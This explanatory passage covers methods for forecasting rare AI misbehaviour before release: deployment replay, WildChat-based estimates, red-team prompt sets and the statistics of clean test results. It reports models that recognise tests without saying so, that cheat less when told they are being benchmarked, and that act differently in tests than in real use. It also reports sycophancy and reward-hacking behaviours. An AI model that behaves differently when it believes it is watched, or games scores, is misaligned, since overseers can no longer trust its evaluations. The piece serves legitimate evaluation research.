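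The small effect of changed inputs is encouraging, but it comes from successive versions of one product, released months apart. Williams and colleagues warn against expecting the same when a new model is much more capable than the last. Even while a single model was in use, rates often varied more from week to week than between releases, although changes to the model's instructions may explain some of that variation.

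### What the method would have caught

A replay would have tested the sycophantic GPT-4o on real messages before launch, but the A/B test did that too. The replay would have revealed the sycophancy only if someone had listed it among the behaviours to count or the automatic search in step 3 had found it.

There is some evidence that the search works. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found it when they ran the search on a simulated release of that model. However, this was a retrospective test on a single, fairly common behaviour. For GPT-5.4, they searched about 700,000 real conversations and found no new misbehaviour. A behaviour that occurs in 2.9 of every 100,000 replies would appear about 20 times in a sample of that size, and almost certainly at least ten times. The researchers assumed that the search detects anything that occurs ten times, so they concluded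 that no new misbehaviour occurred in more than 2.9 of every 100,000 replies.

The breakdown of safeguards in long conversations would be harder to catch, because each replay stops after one reply and the old model wrote all the earlier ones. A replay therefore can't show whether the new model's own replies would gradually lead a distressed user into danger. Simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in early experiments, but those experiments assessed the forecasts in general and could easily miss a rare failure after hundreds of messages.

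### Public conversations as a substitute

Because outsiders don't have OpenAI's records, Williams and colleagues repeated the replay with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older ChatGPT models in return for sharing their chats. Predictions based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. They correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

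Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five models and found that 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand replies from one that occurs once in a million, but too coarse for most release decisions. For six behaviours linked to tools and long tasks, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. WildChat contains little such work, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages.

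Outside testers also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which makes deception harder to grade. When this reasoning was hidden from the grader, the average error for deceptive and similar behaviours rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

### A test with no failures

Developers often test safety with *red-team prompts*, which people write to provoke harmful answers. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compared two well-known collections of these prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real messages to chatbots, using one similarity measure based on the words and another based on a neural network's representation of the text. The red-team prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 and 0.19 to one another on the two measures, but 0.057 and 0.055 to the real messages.

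The real messages came from ordinary use. Kaur points out that red-team prompts could differ greatly from ordinary messages and still resemble what attackers write, which is what their designers intend. Nobody can check this without a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none. The figures also compare the text of prompts and messages, not how often chatbots fail on them, so they don't show how wrong a forecast from red-team prompts would be.

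They do matter for how we read a perfect score. Suppose a model answers 1,000 test prompts without a failure. If it fails on each prompt with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{1000}$. The usual upper limit is the value of $p$ at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{n}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

For 1,000 prompts, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3%. A rate that high would mean 30,000 failures in 10 million uses, though the true number could be zero. The limit is higher if the prompts are variations on a few templates. With ten variations per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their results, 1,000 prompts are equivalent to about 530 independent ones by Kaur's formula, and the limit rises to nearly 0.6%.

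All of this applies only to the population the prompts were drawn from. Suppose the 1,000 prompts were short exchanges, and that long conversations make up 5% of real use and fail a fifth of the time. Ten million uses would then include 100,000 failures in long conversations, over three times the supposed maximum. Importance weighting can't help, because the test contains no long conversations to weight more heavily.

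A representative test also has to be large. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe help with self-harm in 3.7 of every 100,000 real replies. A random sample of 1,000 replies would have a 96% chance of containing none of these, while 10 million replies would contain about 370. Kaur doesn't conclude that clean results are worthless. A model that fails on 1% of the prompts in a population has only a 0.5% chance of passing all 520 prompts in a random sample, so a clean result is good evidence against failures that common.

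### Models that recognise a test

A test can also mislead because the model responds to signs that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave records of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They also checked how often GPT-5.2 had mentioned in its reasoning that someone might be testing it.

| Source of the record | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions a test of behaviour |
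|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% |
| Tests for gaming the score | 100% | 1.2% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% |

The copy relied largely on obvious signs, such as questions in exam style. It was answering a direct question, so the first column measures whether the signs are there, and a model busy with a task may not use them. But a model can also recognize a test without mentioning it. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, which cites testing by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, and disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that, based on the institute's pre-release tests, several properties that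 help monitors catch misbehaving AI systems appear to be weakening.

A model's recognition that it is being tested distorts the test only if it changes what the model does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a tentative experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut this to 7%. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate went from 57% to 53%.

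Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in tests and in comparable real situations when they ran into warnings or restrictions during long tasks. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose made it do much better if the stated purpose was correct and much worse if it was wrong. Developers therefore can't correct a test score by assuming that real behaviour is always somewhat worse.

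### Why test on unusual prompts at all

Sampling ordinary conversations is a poor way to find rare, dangerous failures. Suppose a model fails dangerously in 1% of conversations of a certain kind, and that one in 100,000 conversations is of that kind. The failure then occurs once in 10 million conversations. A random sample of a million would contain about ten of the relevant kind and have roughly a 10% chance of including a failure. If testers suspect the weakness and write 500 such conversations themselves, their chance of finding it is over 99%.

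OpenAI acknowledges that its experiments with deployment simulation can't measure behaviours that occur in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages, and it considers targeted tests better for rare but severe failures. Attackers are another reason to use targeted tests. They look for prompts that work and then repeat them, so a prompt's past frequency doesn't show how often people will send it once they know it works.

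A targeted test doesn't estimate how often a failure will occur in practice, unless the testers know how much more common difficult cases are in the test than in real use and correct for the difference. Williams and colleagues suggest doing this in future, with a sample that deliberately over-represents risky conversations.

A high rate of successful attacks doesn't show that a test is good either. Kaur gives the example of an attack campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against a model, the odds that the model is unsafe drop by a factor of nine, because the campaign fails against 10% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of both, its failure doesn't change the odds at all. Testers can't tell which kind of campaign they have unless they try it on models already known to be safe or unsafe, and Kaur found that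 almost no laboratory reports doing this.

The two kinds of test may overlap more than their designs suggest. Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.4 judge 15 models' replies to ordinary WildChat prompts, then compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates scenarios meant to provoke serious misbehaviour. For the 11 models in both rankings, the order was the same in 53 of the 55 pairs. One possible explanation is that ordinary conversations reveal something about severe failures. Another is that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect common faults, such as poorly judged refusals, in which case the agreement is no evidence about severe ones. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which is right.

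By December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) listed deployment simulation alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits. Even together, these methods depend on past conversations or on failures that testers have thought of, and a new kind of product may have neither. In 2026, OpenAI described such a case, involving an internal model that was built to work on its own for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. When a small group of staff used the model under monitoring, it behaved in unwanted ways that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on this behavior, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored staff access under continued monitoring.
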